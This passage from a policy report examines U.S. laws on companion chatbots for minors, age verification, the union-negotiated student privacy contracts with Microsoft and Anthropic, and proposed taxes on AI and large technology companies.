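| Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Hawaii's in effect; the rest in 2027 | A companion with safeguards, usually if the company knows or should know the user's age |
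| Rhode Island | Takes effect in 2027 | The same companion as an adult, with notices and a crisis protocol |

These laws generally protect minors, usually defined as anyone under 18, and none sets a cutoff at 16. Most still allow 15-year-olds to use companion chatbots.

New York's law comes closest to the AFT's demand because it bans, for minors, most of the features that make a chatbot a companion. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, or bring up personal matters from an earlier session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, and companies that break it face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

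The law may also affect schoolwork, because it bars a chatbot from implying that it has a "professional relationship" or "authority figure role" with a minor. An AI that presents itself as a child's tutor could conceivably break that rule. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling on whether the law covers general chatbots, and noted a news report that gave June 2027 as the starting date.

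California took a different route with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. Companies that allow children to use a chatbot must assess its risks before release, submit to independent audits and turn off its long-term memory by default. A company that identifies minors and keeps them out is exempt from nearly all of these requirements. Some smaller companies may well exclude teenagers to avoid the cost of an audit, and the effect in California would then be something like a ban up to 18.

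In Congress, only the GUARD Act resembles what the union wants. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit self-harm from them. As of late June, the full Senate had not voted on it.

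Other bills would regulate chatbots for children without a general ban. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved two of them by voice vote, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative design and forbid advertising to minors through chatbots. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill, regretted in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee had removed people's right to sue under it. In June a Republican and a Democrat introduced a third bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which also relies on safeguards, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). None of these bills appears to have become law.

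In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Such an inquiry collects information from companies and doesn't set an age limit.

### How a company would know who is 15

Asking users for their birth date is easy, but they can easily lie. Proposed California rules reject self-declared ages, and New York accepts them only from users who say they are minors.

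California will rely mainly on the operating systems of phones and computers, which must collect a user's age when someone sets up an account and then pass an age bracket to each app. The brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Because one bracket begins at 16, a state that adopted the AFT's age limit could use the same signal unchanged. The system works only if the account belongs to the person using the device, so a boy who inherits his mother's old tablet, still on her account, would look like an adult.

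The signal often doesn't work in a web browser, where the proposed rules would instead let companies estimate age from a face, check a government document, or use cryptography to confirm that someone is not a minor without learning anything else. Estimating age from a face would be a poor way to enforce a limit of 16, since a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old can look alike. Many 16-year-olds also have no driver's license to show. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would build a tool to predict which users are under 18 and move them to a more restricted ChatGPT.

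All of these methods also burden adults. To keep 15-year-olds out, a company has to check adults too, and some adults will not want to link their identity to what they tell a chatbot. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of New York's bill, the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected that the bill would effectively put every user behind an age check. The final law addresses part of the privacy concern by requiring companies to delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow legal exceptions, and to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. That makes a leak less harmful, but an adult still has to pass the check or accept the children's version.

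### Free speech, lonely teenagers and the choice of 16

ITIF accuses the GUARD Act of "trampling free speech". The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates also consider its language too broad. Hawley replies, in IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, that the bill is "very modest" and leaves companies free to offer children chatbots suited to their age. The AFT's version would restrict fewer people, because 16- and 17-year-olds could still use companion chatbots. Regulating features, as New York does, raises the same objection, because a rule against flattery or personal opinions more plainly restricts what a chatbot may say than an age limit does.

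A separate objection is that a ban takes the decision away from parents. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises it against a milder bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Under a total ban like the AFT's, a mother who thought a companion chatbot was helping her shy 15-year-old could not let him use it. The union might answer that she can't let him buy cigarettes either, but the evidence of harm is far stronger for cigarettes.

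That boy is the hardest case for the ban. If classmates avoid him and he can't talk to his family, a chatbot may be the only thing he confides in, and losing it won't give him a friend. The union would presumably cite point 5, which calls for schools with health and social services in the building. But a ban could take effect within months, while a district needs money and several years to hire enough counselors. Yet a teenager with nobody else to talk to is also the one most at risk if the chatbot answers badly. A reasonable compromise would let him keep asking a general chatbot for advice, but stop it from posing as his friend and make it direct him to a person when he is in danger.

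The ten points include no reason for choosing 16. ITIF opposes blanket bans, but its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) provides one, stating that children generally don't fully develop deductive reasoning and a grasp of long-term consequences until about 15 or 16. Sixteen is also familiar from the debate over social media. The psychologist Jean Twenge urged senators to set a minimum age of 16 for social media and either 16 or 18 for companion apps, according to Fox News.

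Hawaii State Department of Education (2026) supported a higher age limit, keeping students under 18 away from companion chatbots. Emotional dependence does not obviously become safe at 16, and if the Raine case supports any age limit, it supports 18. A limit of 16 does leave older teenagers some freedom, and they will soon be adults with unrestricted access anyway. Weingarten said "at least" in her speech, so the union could support a limit of 18 without contradicting her.

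## The privacy and safety standard and the contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic

Point 7 of the plan, a "gold standard" for safety and privacy, depended only on companies agreeing to sign a contract, and Microsoft and Anthropic had done so by November 2026. The contract sets strict rules on pupils' data, but these protect a district only when it uses certain products, and usually only if it asks for the protection.

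### What federal law leaves open

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education money. It lets parents see their child's records and generally requires a school to get their consent before giving identifiable records to outsiders. The law makes an exception for "school officials", who can include a company that works for the school under its direct control. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* rely on this exception, so a teacher with the district's authorization can upload a child's essay without asking the parents.

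The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to companies, not schools. It requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting the children's personal information, though the Federal Trade Commission has let schools consent on parents' behalf for educational uses. Most eighth graders are too old to be covered.

Weingarten said that FERPA and HIPAA, the health privacy law, "never envisioned the advent of AI", according to AFT's September release. For example, a school that lets a company read a student's essay to suggest corrections has not clearly said whether the company may also use the essay to improve its product. FERPA does not protect records once someone has removed the identifying details, and an AI model can learn from an essay with no name on it. Parents also can't sue under FERPA. Its main penalty is the loss of federal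 money, which would punish the school for something a company did.

The gap is narrower than the union suggests. Since 2016, California has barred school technology companies from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising, and many other states have similar laws. But most of these laws are older than ChatGPT and leave it unclear how far a company may use pupils' work to develop AI.

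### From a demand to two contracts

Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the first agreement on September 7, 2026, and announced it in New York two days later. The contract, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is 31 pages long. The union calls its terms the National AI Safety & Privacy Standard, or the Standard.

In July, Anthropic had launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for educators in American schools, and said it was working with the AFT to align its terms with the coming standard. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the union announced Anthropic's agreement on November 10 and that it took effect that day.

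As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have signed. In September Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" and that she hoped they would sign soon. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Google has not announced an agreement either, and there is no public sign that it is negotiating one. A district whose pupils use ChatGPT or Gemini would therefore have to negotiate similar terms on its own.

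### What the companies agreed to

Each contract is between the Academy and the AI company, and no school district is a party. The company promises the Academy that it will offer the terms to any American district that licenses its educational AI products. A district can then add the terms to its own contract with the company, which lets the district enforce them itself.

The contract has ten principles, and most have a limit that matters in practice.

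| Principle | Main rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | The company may not use pupils' or teachers' data to train AI | It may use the data for safety and security |
| 2. Data minimization | The company collects only what the product needs | A district can approve tracking or biometrics in writing |
| 3. Ownership | Data belongs to the school and its pupils; no sale or advertising | Deletion can take 180 days |
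| 4. Human oversight | People can review AI decisions; no companion features | The rule against automated grading is only something the Academy will teach |
| 5. Accountability | Outside certification, notice of breaches, remedies | The company gets time to fix a violation |
| 6. Security | Encryption, limited staff access, yearly outside tests | The Academy sees full results only on request |
| 7. Transparency | Plain-language guides for families | Families and districts cannot enforce this part |
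| 8. Equity | The same features for all pupils under one subscription; an independent study | A tool may work worse for some groups if the company discloses it and plans a remedy |
| 9. No lock-in | Districts control major new features and can export data free | Notice may be an email or a web page |
| 10. Long-term duties | The training and sale bans outlast the contract | Some other duties can end after two years |

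The definition of student data includes names, grades, what a pupil types into the program, the program's responses, her location, the device she uses and any information the program retains about her. A school or company that is unsure whether something counts should treat it as student data. A wider category, "Covered Data", also includes anything teachers and administrators enter or generate.

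The company may not use Covered Data to train or improve any AI model, even after removing names. It also may not train on imitation essays that a program has modeled on real ones. The ban applies to data the company collected before it signed, and it never expires.

The exception covers safety and security, such as detecting threats of violence, grooming or signs that a pupil may harm herself. A company may use pupils' messages to improve a filter that detects these dangers, but not to improve the chatbot in general. It must use as little data as possible and show that each use qualifies. This seems reasonable, since a filter developed without real 13-year-olds' messages about self-harm would probably miss some of them. But compliance is hard to check from outside the company. The contract provides for a yearly statement, signed by a senior officer, that nothing learned from this data has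 reached other products, but the company has to supply it only "upon request".

Separate rules cover "telemetry", which is technical data about how a product runs, such as how often a feature crashes, after the company has removed anything that could reasonably identify a person. The company may use it to fix faults and "make product improvements", but not for advertising, profiles of pupils or "generative-model training". The last phrase is narrower than the main ban, which covers every AI model. A company could argue that it may use telemetry to train a non-generative model, such as one that chooses which exercise to show next.

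AFT overstates the limits on tracking when it says in its release that under the agreement "students can never be tracked". A district can approve behavioral tracking, keystroke logging or facial recognition in writing. Microsoft also obtained an exemption from the tracking limits for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help pupils practice public speaking. The exemption makes sense, because a program can't coach a speech without analyzing the speaker's voice, and Microsoft may use the data only for coaching.

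### Audits, breaches and remedies

If someone gains unauthorized access to Covered Data, the company must notify the district within 72 hours after it learns of the access or has good reason to suspect it. The contract does not require the company to notify parents.

The audits are mostly certifications by outside firms. Microsoft has current certificates for security and privacy, but not for ISO 42001, the standard on managing AI and the only required certification specifically about AI. It aims to get that certificate by December 31, 2027, almost 16 months into the two-year agreement.

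A district that has added the terms can end its contract over a serious violation that the company does not fix, and can seek whatever damages the contract or the law allows. In the union's release, UFT president Michael Mulgrew said this lets districts "seek damages from bad actors who break the rules". But Anthropic's K-12 terms cap damages at $100 or the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Claude for Teachers is free, so a district using it could recover at most $100 unless it negotiates a different cap or state law overrides this one. The district's stronger remedies are to end the contract or ask a court to stop the violation.

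The Academy has a different remedy: publicity. If it believes a company has broken the rules, the two must first discuss a fix, and the company gets a "reasonable" time to make it. If they disagree, senior people on both sides must consult. The Academy or the AFT can expel the company from the Standard and announce it only after these steps, and usually after giving the company five business days to comment on the announcement. The company must then report the expulsion on its website. The Academy, the AFT or a district can go to court sooner to stop serious ongoing harm.

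Expulsion would embarrass Microsoft, but the Academy would have to be willing to do that to one of its funders. Microsoft has also agreed to defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or user sues them over Microsoft's products. This protection is sensible for a union that vouches for software it did not write, but it gives the union another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The agreement with Microsoft lasts until September 2028, and renewing it requires written agreement from both sides. Microsoft can leave earlier with 60 days' notice. A district that had already added the terms to its own contract would presumably keep them until that contract ended, and Microsoft still couldn't sell the data it had collected or use it for training.

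The duty to report breaches after the contract ends is less certain, because two of the contract's principles conflict. Principle 9 keeps the duty in force for as long as the company has the data, but principle 10 ends it after two years or when the company no longer has the data, whichever comes first. If hackers stole essays that a company had kept for three years after the contract ended, its lawyers would cite principle 10 to argue that it didn't have to report the breach.

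### Whether a district has to ask

News reports disagreed about how the terms would take effect on November 1. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reported that they "will apply to existing contracts" from that date, while K-12 Dive reported that districts could add them.

K-12 Dive was right that districts must opt in. Under the contract, Microsoft makes the protections available "upon request", and the ten principles apply to a district that "has opted in". Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, states that from November 1 districts "can add them" to new or existing agreements without renegotiating. The offer opened that day, about five weeks before the contract's deadline. A district that has not opted in still has its previous privacy terms.

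How the Standard applies to Anthropic is less clear. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which is based on the union's announcement, reports that the Standard "automatically applies" to the company's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan also reported that it would apply to existing agreements. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has the same "upon request" and "opted in" wording as Microsoft's. *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) is closer to the contract, describing the company as allowing districts more protections.

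Anthropic can give every district the terms without waiting for a request, and may have done so. A district would still be wise to get them in writing, because the main body of Anthropic's published K-12 terms does not mention the Standard. One clause also makes those published terms and the documents they incorporate the "entire understanding" between the company and the customer. In a dispute, Anthropic could cite that clause against a district that had relied on a press release.

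### One essay, from upload to deletion

A 12-year-old writes an essay about a family argument on vacation in Maine, and her spelling shows signs of dyslexia. Her district has added the Standard to its Microsoft contract. Her teacher uploads the essay to a Microsoft program made for schools and asks how the girl could organize it better.

The essay, the teacher's question and the program's answer are all Covered Data, even if the teacher removed the girl's name first. Microsoft must store them in North America or the European Union, encrypt them and limit which employees can see them. Microsoft may use the essay to produce the suggestions but may not train a model on it. If the teacher also asks for a grade, the contract doesn't require the program to refuse, as long as the teacher can review the result.

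The argument in the essay might trigger a filter for signs of abuse. Microsoft could then keep the passage for as long as it reasonably needs to investigate, and could use it to make the filter more accurate. The program also records that an upload took nine seconds and failed once. After Microsoft removes anything that could identify the girl or her teacher, that record is telemetry, which Microsoft may use to make uploads more reliable.

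The program might also save a note that the girl has trouble with paragraphs. She, or her parents through the school, must be able to see the note, erase it and turn off the program's memory.

In June the district deletes the year's essays. Microsoft then has 180 days, until December, to remove hers from its active systems. It also has up to 180 days to clear backup copies, but the contract is unclear about whether that period starts in June or after the essay is removed from active systems. If it starts after that removal, a copy could survive for nearly a year. A legal dispute or an open safety investigation could extend that further. The district can ask for written confirmation once the essay is gone.

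Under these terms, the district controls the essay, so the girl and her parents can't order its deletion themselves. A parent who wants it deleted has to ask the school.

### What Claude for Teachers adds and leaves out

Only educators may use Claude for Teachers, so pupils' data reaches it through their teachers. Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers* states that the program is free until July 30, 2028, and that the company does not train models on the conversations. Schools can set up accounts for their staff, or teachers can sign up on their own with a school email address.

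Teachers who sign up alone take on more risk because they promise that they have legal authority to share pupils' records with Anthropic, and that authority normally belongs to the school or district. This was easy to miss when the program launched, because Anthropic gave the example of a teacher uploading a class roster, test data, attendance records and notes. Reimers objected to that example in *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*. According to Sparks, the company clarified in August that uploading pupils' work without the district's approval might still break FERPA. On its help page, Anthropic now tells teachers without authorization not to enter identifiable information about pupils.

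The terms also require the customer to defend Anthropic against claims over data the customer entered. If a parent sued over an essay a teacher had uploaded from her own account, Anthropic could in principle ask her to pay for its defense. Public districts can avoid this duty where state law forbids them to accept it, but this exception does not cover teachers with individual accounts.

Those teachers also appear to be outside the Standard, because it protects only an "educational entity" that licenses a product. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, teachers who signed up with a district email address can move into their district's organization once the district sets one up. That would put them under the district's terms. Until then, only Anthropic's own terms apply to them.

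On some points, Anthropic's own terms are stricter than the Standard.

| | The Standard | Anthropic's K-12 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a breach | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Deletion when a district leaves | Up to 180 days after the district orders it, with at least 30 days to export data first | Within 30 days, with some exceptions |
| Checks on the company | Certificates from outside firms | Certificates, plus one audit a year that the district usually pays for |
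| Changes to the terms | Both sides must agree in writing | Anthropic can change them with notice; for public districts, major changes usually wait for renewal |

The Standard cannot reduce any stronger protection a district already has, so a district does not have to choose between the columns. For Claude, the Standard mainly makes existing protections permanent. Without it, Anthropic could loosen its terms when a contract came up for renewal. The Standard also adds duties largely unrelated to data, such as publishing guides for families.

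Anthropic tightened its terms before or around the time it signed. Its *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), in force from July 14, banned the sale of pupils' data but did not explicitly ban marketing or building profiles of pupils. The current version explicitly bans both. The union's negotiators may have won that change, though state privacy laws and criticism from teachers would also have given Anthropic reason to make it.

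### Products the contract does not reach

The Standard applies only to generative AI products that a company has "primarily designed and marketed" for schools. It excludes general-purpose software for writing, communication, search and office work, even when a school has licensed it.

This could exclude a lot of what pupils use. If the girl writes her essay in an ordinary word processor and asks its built-in assistant to fix the spelling, the assistant is probably outside the Standard, though it reads the same essay. Her district's other contracts might protect her, but she has no way to tell which rules apply. Sparks describes Microsoft's Copilot notebooks, an AI workspace for pupils' own materials. These could be classed as an educational product or as an office product with a school edition, and Microsoft would make that decision first. The contract doesn't list the products it covers,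 so a district should ask Microsoft for a list before relying on the contract.

A second gap is in the coverage of other companies' products. Sparks reports that the security rules extend to outside vendors "like Khanmigo or PowerSchool", but the contract applies those rules to subprocessors, companies that handle data on Microsoft's behalf. A tutoring company that rents computing power from Microsoft and sells its program directly to a school does not seem to be a subprocessor, and the contract excludes cloud services. That company would have to sign the Standard itself.

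It has little obligation to do so. Weingarten wanted schools to stop buying from companies that could not meet the standard. Under the contract, those companies lose only the Academy's business and the right to claim that they meet the Standard.

### When data without a name leads back to a child

De-identified data can sometimes reveal who it came from, because details that each fit many people may fit only one person when combined. The essay about Maine comes from an example in Sparks's article, in which a teacher has also uploaded plans for a reading group for pupils with a certain type of dyslexia. A second teacher then asks an AI program to help write a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Even if none of the three texts contains a name, together they connect one child to a disability and a divorce.

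Sparks reports that in several recent studies AI models could often identify people in anonymized data by comparing background facts and writing styles. None of the studies used pupils' data. Identifying people may be easier in schools than in most settings, since a class is small and its members share a town and a timetable, but this is an untested guess.

The Standard addresses much of this risk. Essays and letters are Covered Data, and removing names does not permit a company to train on them. The remaining risk is in telemetry, which a company may link to a particular district. In a district with only one deaf pupil, a log showing that someone used live captions every morning would point to that child, even if it contained nothing she wrote.

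By definition, data that could reasonably identify her is not telemetry, so the full rules should apply to that log. But the company decides what counts as telemetry and may leave it out of the data it lets a district export, so the district would have trouble finding data wrongly counted as telemetry. A better rule would require an outside expert to try to identify pupils from a sample of the telemetry each year and give the districts the results. The contract's yearly security tests check whether outsiders can break in, not whether telemetry can identify pupils.

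### Contracts or a law

Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reports that the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the agreement with Microsoft, but that its executive director, Josh Golin, objected that the job should never have fallen to the unions.

One reason to agree with him is that contracts leave work to schools. A district has to know that the Standard exists, ask for it, decide which document prevails if two conflict, and choose how long to keep data. Where COPPA requires a parent's consent for a child under 13, Microsoft's contract makes the district obtain it or turn the product off. The Academy must complete a 25-item checklist before it uses a product with real data. A district with one technology employee would struggle to do the same for every program it buys.

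A law could cover every company, including OpenAI and Google. It could also cover every pupil, even in districts that never asked to be covered. A state attorney general could enforce it without first consulting Microsoft's senior staff, and it wouldn't expire in 2028.

The union does not dispute this. Weingarten said in September that it would "keep fighting" for federal and state rules, according to Sparks, and in November that she wanted the Standard written into law. She argues in defense that schools are using these products now. She said the union could "get angrier and angrier" or act, and that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list".

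She is right that a contract in 2026 is better for pupils than a law that may never pass. Lawmakers might treat the contracts as a reason to do nothing, since a company can now tell a legislature that schools already have protection. But the Standard could help a legislature, because two large AI companies have accepted its terms and would have trouble arguing that the same rules are impossible to follow.

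### Rules for tools the union wants out of elementary schools

The Standard does not ban student-facing AI at any age. It requires the company to let districts turn its educational products on or off by grade, age and use, and to allow tighter settings for children under 13. The main exception is that the company may not offer school users of any age companion features, which are designed to simulate friendship or create emotional dependence. In school, this rule is stricter than the union's demand for a ban until age 16.

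Weingarten saw no conflict between the contract and the elementary ban. K-12 Dive reported that on the day she announced the Microsoft agreement, she backed the pauses on student-facing AI in New York City and Los Angeles and said schools had to get back to learning "without the cognitive offloading". Mulgrew supported New York's pause too. He told Sparks that teachers with AI training should examine the products before the city considers lifting the pause.

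The Standard and the ban complement each other. Even with the ban, privacy rules would be needed for high school students, who would still use AI, and for elementary pupils whose teachers upload their work. A district that follows the ban also needs a way to switch products off for younger grades, which the Standard guarantees. Privacy rules can't replace the ban, because a chatbot that keeps a child's schoolwork confidential can still do the work for her.

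But the contract omits the union's position on elementary schools. It calls the Standard a "seal of excellence", and a company could show that seal to a principal who is choosing a chatbot for second graders. The principal could buy the product and follow every rule in the contract while still doing what the union opposes. When the agreements come up for renewal in 2028, the union could fix this by requiring companies to turn student tools off by default for elementary grades, so that a district would have to decide to turn them on.

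## The tax on large technology companies

Point 10, the tax on large technology companies' "earnings" and "some business operations", is the least detailed of the union's main demands. In May, the union did not give a rate, list the companies, explain which operations it meant, or say whether the tax would be federal or state. It also did not promise the money to schools. Its only example of the harm the tax should pay for was workers losing their jobs to AI.

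The resolution that AFT delegates adopted at the July convention adds some detail. It supports a "substantial" tax on big technology companies, "AI-driven profits", data centers and large automated systems. Sparks described it as a tax on AI developers, but the wording is much broader. It could cover a phone maker that buys its AI from another company, because the phone maker is still a big technology company, and a carmaker with robots on its assembly line, because that is a large automated system. "AI-driven profits" would also be hard to measure. For example, when Google shows an advertisement beside an AI-written answer, its accounts do not separate the profit that came from the AI.

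Jones and Beam wrote in June that schools would "presumably" get some of the money. The resolution lists public education among eight uses, along with job retraining, pensions, health care, housing, climate, infrastructure and aid to disrupted communities. It doesn't divide the money among them, and it still doesn't set a tax rate or identify which government would impose the tax.

Some coverage misstated the tax's purpose. Particle.news' *AFT President Unveils 10-Point Plan to Limit Screens and Student-Facing AI* describes a tax "to fund independent research", but the research consortium is a separate point in the plan. Chalkbeat reported that Weingarten suggested public and philanthropic money for the consortium. Congress could spend some of the tax revenue on research, but the union has not asked for that.

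The companies' early agreement to the union's safety terms did not cover the tax. Union spokesman Andrew Crook told Chalkbeat that the union had not asked Microsoft and OpenAI about it. Anthropic is the third company that pays for the union's teacher training, and its head, Dario Amodei, has suggested a similar idea. He said the government could take 3 percent of the revenue from the use of AI models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", though not in his economic interest.

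### Profits or revenue

The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so the simplest tax on large technology companies would be a surcharge. With a surcharge of one percentage point, a company with $50 billion in taxable profit would owe another $500 million.

A surcharge would miss some of the companies the union has most in mind. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalog of tax designs from Vanderbilt University, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. The profitable companies pay far less than 21 percent. The paper cites estimates from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher corporate taxes, which put the effective rate at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 for Meta, 2.4 for Microsoft and 1.4 for Amazon. One reason is bonus depreciation, which lets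 a company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it buys it. These deductions would also reduce what a company owed under a surcharge on taxable profit.

A company owes a tax on revenue whether or not it makes a profit. That makes it a workable way to tax AI laboratories that run at a loss, but it can exceed the entire profit of a business with thin margins. At 3 percent, a company with $100 million in sales and $2 million in profit would owe $3 million. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) warns that high effective rates could stop some data centers from being built.

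### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

Maryland has the closest thing to a tech tax for schools. In 2021 its legislature overrode the governor's veto of a tax on revenue from digital advertising in the state. Rates range from 2.5 to 10 percent depending on a company's worldwide revenue, with the top rate starting at $15 billion. If Google earned $500 million from advertisements shown in Maryland, it would owe $50 million. Most of the money goes to the Blueprint for Maryland's Future, the state's program to improve its public schools. Legislative analysts had forecast that the tax would raise as much as $250 million a year.

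The tax has been in litigation for most of its existence. A county judge struck it down in October 2022. Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in May 2023, saying the companies should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a narrower provision, which forbade companies to show the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, violated the First Amendment. That ruling left the tax itself in place.

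One argument against Maryland's law is that it violates the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars states from imposing taxes that discriminate against online business. Maryland taxes advertisements on a website but not the same advertisements in a printed newspaper. This argument would not apply to a tax passed by Congress, which could write an exception to its own law.

A tax on technology companies could face a free speech challenge anywhere. Illinois passed a $200 million tax on social media companies in 2026, based on how many Illinois residents use each service. In *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act*, Masnick (2026) argues that the tax is unconstitutional because the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax that singled out newspapers. A tax on AI companies might face the same challenge, since chatbots produce text, but a tax on the companies' electricity use would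 be much easier to defend.

### A charge on each use of AI

AI companies measure their product in tokens, small pieces of text often shorter than a word, and bill large customers by the token. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argued in an op-ed republished by his office that the government could therefore tax tokens directly.

U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar introduced on August 6, would tax large AI companies. Each would owe either 2 percent of the market value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including some deals with its own affiliates, whichever is higher. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he chose the higher of the two so that companies could not escape the tax by redefining a token.

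Suppose a company sells $10 billion worth of AI services and also offers free AI in its search engine, and the tokens it processes for both are worth $20 billion. Its tax would be $300 million based on revenue or $400 million based on tokens, and it would pay the larger amount. The token-based tax is larger whenever the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

This depends on which tokens count. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, counts every token a company processes. But *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to the tokens companies "sell". If only those counted, the free search answers would not count, and the token amount would almost never be larger, because 2 percent of sales is less than 3 percent of sales.

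Both rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 percent. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as child care, housing and education. School districts could apply for money to hire reading aides, for instance, but they would compete with cities, tribes, colleges and nonprofits.

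The AFT supports this bill, and Weingarten joined the press call that announced it. The bill is therefore the best guide to what the union would accept, though it is considerably narrower than the July resolution. It would impose a federal tax at a stated rate on AI companies, rather than on large technology companies in general, and would spend the revenue on jobs first.

### People, machines and data centers

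A different approach starts from the taxes employers already pay. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, calls the price of a token the "wage paid for machine labor" and points out that employers pay payroll taxes on people but not on AI. It adds that companies can deduct their AI spending. They can also deduct wages, so the payroll tax is the main difference when a company rents AI by the token.

An employer that pays a clerk $60,000 also owes $4,590 in payroll tax, at the usual 7.65 percent, but owes none if it spends the $60,000 on tokens instead. A 2 percent token tax, passed on in full, would add $1,200. Casar's office says the bill would help cancel out the tax break for automation, and in this example it would cancel about a quarter.

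Bonus depreciation gives equipment a further advantage. A company that buys $1 billion worth of servers can cut its tax bill by $210 million in the first year instead of spreading the saving over several. It would get most of that money eventually anyway, so it gains mainly by having it sooner. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Democratic Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end this treatment for data centers. ITEP's researchers favor changing depreciation rules so that the tax code treats machines and workers about equally.

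Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the same complaint about payroll taxes on the day of Weingarten's speech. In an op-ed reprinted in *Warren for TIME* (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026), she called for higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a wealth tax, and a stronger minimum tax on the largest companies. She also proposed a new tax on the energy that AI data centers use, but did not give a rate.

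A House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports that Salinas expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data center that drew a steady 100 megawatts would pay about $8.8 million a year. Electricity is easier to measure than "AI-driven profits", but a meter can't separate the electricity used for AI from that used for other work in the same building, which may include storing bank records and family photographs.

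| Proposal | What it would tax | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AFT resolution | Technology companies, AI profits, automation, data centers | Schools and seven other purposes |
| Casar's bill | AI tokens or AI revenue | Public jobs, some of them in schools |
| Warren's plan | Data center energy; corporate profits; wealth | Health care, education, a job guarantee |
| Salinas's bill | Data center electricity | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup, infrastructure |
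| Wyden's plan | Data center operators' revenue | Displaced workers |
| Sanders's bill | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, at 50 percent | A public stake in the companies |
| Maryland's law | Digital advertising revenue | Mostly schools |

Wyden published a draft in August and followed it with fuller proposals on October 23, which the Senate Finance Committee announced in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The proposals pair the data center tax with help for workers who lose their jobs, according to Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that would use technology companies' profits to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

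### What 1 percent would raise

The AFT has published no estimate of what its tax would raise. The table below is only an illustration and uses a rate of 1 percent because it is easy to scale up. The figures are rounded and come from five companies' annual accounts for fiscal years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026. Profit is worldwide and after tax. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

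| Company | Profit | 1% of profit | Revenue | 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 132 | 1.3 | 403 | 4.0 |
| Amazon | 78 | 0.8 | 717 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 60 | 0.6 | 201 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 102 | 1.0 | 282 | 2.8 |
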